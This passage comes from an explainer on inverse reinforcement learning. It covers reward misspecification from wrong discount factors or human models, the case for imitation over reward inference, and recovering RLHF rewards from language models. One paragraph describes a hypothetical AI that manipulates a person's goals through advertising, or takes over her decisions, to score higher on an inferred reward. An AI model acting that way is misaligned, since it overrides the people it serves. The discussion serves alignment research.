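| Optimal | none | none |

The soft-optimal model can misdescribe a person's mistakes and still yield a reward that leads a planner to the right policy, as long as she makes the right choice in each decision more often than any particular wrong one. Systematic biases break this condition because they lead her to choose a wrong action more often than the right one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to wider classes of demonstrator models.

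None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2024, Skalse and Abate found that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the learned reward about 0.5 away from the true one, measured by a STARC distance on which exact opposites are 1 apart. A slightly wrong discount factor is therefore not guaranteed to give roughly the right policies, as they had presumed in 2022.

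In the two-action example, suppose the agent spends one more step in X or Y, the expert's discount factor is 0.9, and the learner assumes it is 0.91. The learner could add 182 to the reward for reaching Y and subtract 200 on the next step. At 0.91 these changes cancel, since 0.91 × 200 = 182, so the altered reward fits the expert's choices perfectly. At 0.9 the later penalty is discounted to 180, which makes reaching Y worth 2, while reaching X is worth 1. A planner that uses the expert's real discount factor therefore goes to Y.

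A learner biased toward small numbers would never return this reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set would still have to contain the true reward.

They prove a similar result about small errors in the observed behaviour. The rewards "small" and "reversed" are exact opposites, but they make the expert choose *a* 50.2% and 49.8% of the time, so a sampling error of half a percentage point is enough for a learner to mistake one for the other. Requiring all rewards to have the same size doesn't help, because shaping can make up nearly all of that size. The mistake matters little if the learner has the temperature right, because then a person who chooses almost at random has little to lose by her own standard.

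### Small errors in the human model

Hong and colleagues also found that a small error in the learner's model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but they argue that this worst case is unlikely in practice. They assume that a few parameters describe the reward, and they use the KL divergence to compare the model with the person's real behaviour. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose reward parameters differ from the inferred ones by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

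The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions that happen to be in the data. In the illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees a single action. The person is soft-optimal, as the model assumes, unless she has an extreme goal. In that case, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is narrow enough, the model is still almost exactly right, but the learner misses that the observed action is overwhelming evidence for the extreme goal.

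Real biases don't aim at the learner's data set. Hong and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where c measures how sharply the behaviour depends on the parameters. Roughly, the condition means that if raising the value of chocolate has already made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never makes her switch back. It holds for many natural biases, though they give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

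They also bound the KL divergence for particular biases, but the bounds can be loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is 4.4 nats. "Large", which predicted worst among the five candidate rewards, had a KL divergence of only 2.11.

The experimental results look better than those bounds. In three gridworlds, the learner inferred how much a simulated person valued a distant goal compared with a nearer reward of 1. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, and others underestimated the 30% chance of slipping. The error in the inferred value grew more slowly than the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in the game Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the position of the landing pad.

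Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned the pooled demonstrations to get a "human policy", and gave the learner a series of models that ranged from near-perfect play to that policy. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell smoothly as the model got closer to the human policy.

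This is encouraging for someone who needs to infer one number and already knows what kind of number it is. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' assumption of a single best-fitting reward is usually false. They also object to measuring error by the raw distance between parameters, because that distance can be small between rewards that favour opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The two sets of results are compatible because assuming a unique best reward excludes the shaped alternatives that the discount-factor result depends on. With a broader class of rewards, improving the model of the person may not steadily improve the recovered reward.

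### Which measure would expose a wrong model

Held-out likelihood can't detect the reversed pair, because that pair predicts exactly the same choices as the true one. The usual test of return also fails if the experimenter runs the inferred reward with the inferred decision procedure, because an agent that wants Y and chooses badly gets a return of 0.731, the same as the expert. EVD would detect the error because it replaces the person's decision procedure with an optimal one, and the reversed reward then produces a loss of 1, the maximum possible. EVD would also detect the wrong discount factor if the planner used the right one. A STARC distance would detect both errors.

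Likelihood can sometimes show that no reward fits well under a given model of the person, as when no shared reward explains two experts' choices. But Skalse and Abate study models flexible enough to fit whatever the person does, and with such models a badly wrong reward can still have a perfect likelihood.

EVD and reward distances can be computed only when the true reward is known. An experimenter can give a simulated person a known reward and bias, then check whether a learner that misunderstands the bias still recovers the reward. This check isn't possible for a real person, whose true reward is unknown, so confidence in the inferred reward can't exceed confidence in the model of how that person decides.

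### The case for copying the demonstrator

If a person's goal is so hard to infer, a machine might be safer not trying. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in an Arbital post on apprenticeship learning and mimicry that the "reward" in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is only a classifier of expert-like behaviour, so nobody has to believe that it describes what the expert wants.

Christiano's reading supports a strong case that mimicry is safer, though he doesn't make that case there. All the pairs of goals and decision procedures in the table predict the same behaviour, so a machine that only has to reproduce that behaviour doesn't need to choose between them. It can't pursue the reverse of what the person wants, because it isn't pursuing anything on her behalf. A wrong discount factor or a misunderstood bias does no harm either. If the person usually gets things right, so does the copy,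 and its mistakes are ones that people around her already know how to handle.

Optimising an inferred reward also gives a machine a reason to interfere with the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that could change what someone pursues, for example by manipulative advertising. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to her present goals being what she really wants, and 1% to her really wanting whatever she pursues after the change. The best outcome by her present goals is worth 0.5. If the machine can make her want something easy to get, worth 1 by the new standard, without harming her present goals, the expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. If she pursues her present goals imperfectly, the machine could gain just by taking over her decisions. A machine that imitates a person who doesn't manipulate others has no such incentive.

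Arbital concedes that such a copy will never do better than the expert. Christiano replies that the demonstrators can use AI systems themselves, so their demonstrations may far exceed unaided human ability. He presents this as a suspicion and calls it a big open question.

Christiano thinks a bigger problem is that imitating a person can be harder than achieving the same goal by other means. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier learns that only humans collect stars, so the learner wastes effort trying to collect them when it could have matched the human's score. He proposes that the person inspect the classifier and then demonstrate again without collecting stars, so that the learner can copy the demonstration.

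Copying works well while the situation resembles the demonstrations. It is not especially safe in other situations, since the cloned policy reached X only 26.9% of the time after the swap. A system that copies would need some way to notice that its situation is new and hand back control. The case for copying is strongest when the system works alongside the demonstrator in familiar conditions, and much weaker in the unfamiliar situations for which alignment researchers wanted a reward.

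### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

With language models, researchers may have a record of the true reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce text that scores highly under a reward model, which stands in for human judgement. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover such a reward from a trained model's output.

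Researchers trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then collected toxic outputs from before this training and non-toxic outputs from after it, and fitted a new reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher by a margin. The new reward was a weighted sum of the language model's internal features.

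Their main measure was how accurately the inferred reward separated toxic sentences from non-toxic ones on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. In a simpler test with sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]", they also measured rank correlation. Kendall's tau was 0.40, which means the rewards ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties.

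Joselowitz and colleagues also used the inferred reward to train the original language models again. The table shows the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| Reward used in training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Original reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Inferred reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| Reward inferred from a badly trained model | 16.51% | 23.60% |

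For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the original, and the difference was within the variation across 15 runs. The result for the larger model is weak evidence because the original training reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, which left little effect to reproduce.

These results show that the inferred rewards can predict toxicity labels and support successful re-optimisation for one purpose, but they don't establish that the original reward was recovered. The learner received outputs already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so it could have learned to recognise toxicity without learning anything specific to the reward used in training. The inferred rewards classified toxicity slightly better than the original, which is good for a toxicity filter, but a faithful reconstruction would have copied the original's mistakes.

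Joselowitz and colleagues also found the usual ambiguity. They saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training, and eight rewards with similarly high accuracy scored the same kinds of sentence quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers regard this as a strength, since each reward may reflect a different human preference. But the language model had been trained on only one reward, so the differences reflect what the data left undetermined and are not evidence that people's preferences differ.

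Other work applies IRL to language models mainly for imitation. Ordinary training to predict the next word is behavioural cloning on text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adds a term that links the values of successive steps, so that the model learns from whole sequences as well as single words. The paper also extracts rewards and suggests that they could make later training on human preferences more robust. The rewards could be useful in this way without matching anything the writers of the text wanted.

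The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the potential transparency of language models as one reason for studying them. Language models are also better than human behaviour for testing reward recovery, because an experimenter who has kept the original reward model can score the same outputs with both the original and inferred rewards and measure how far the scores disagree. These outputs can include some from a model optimised on the inferred reward.
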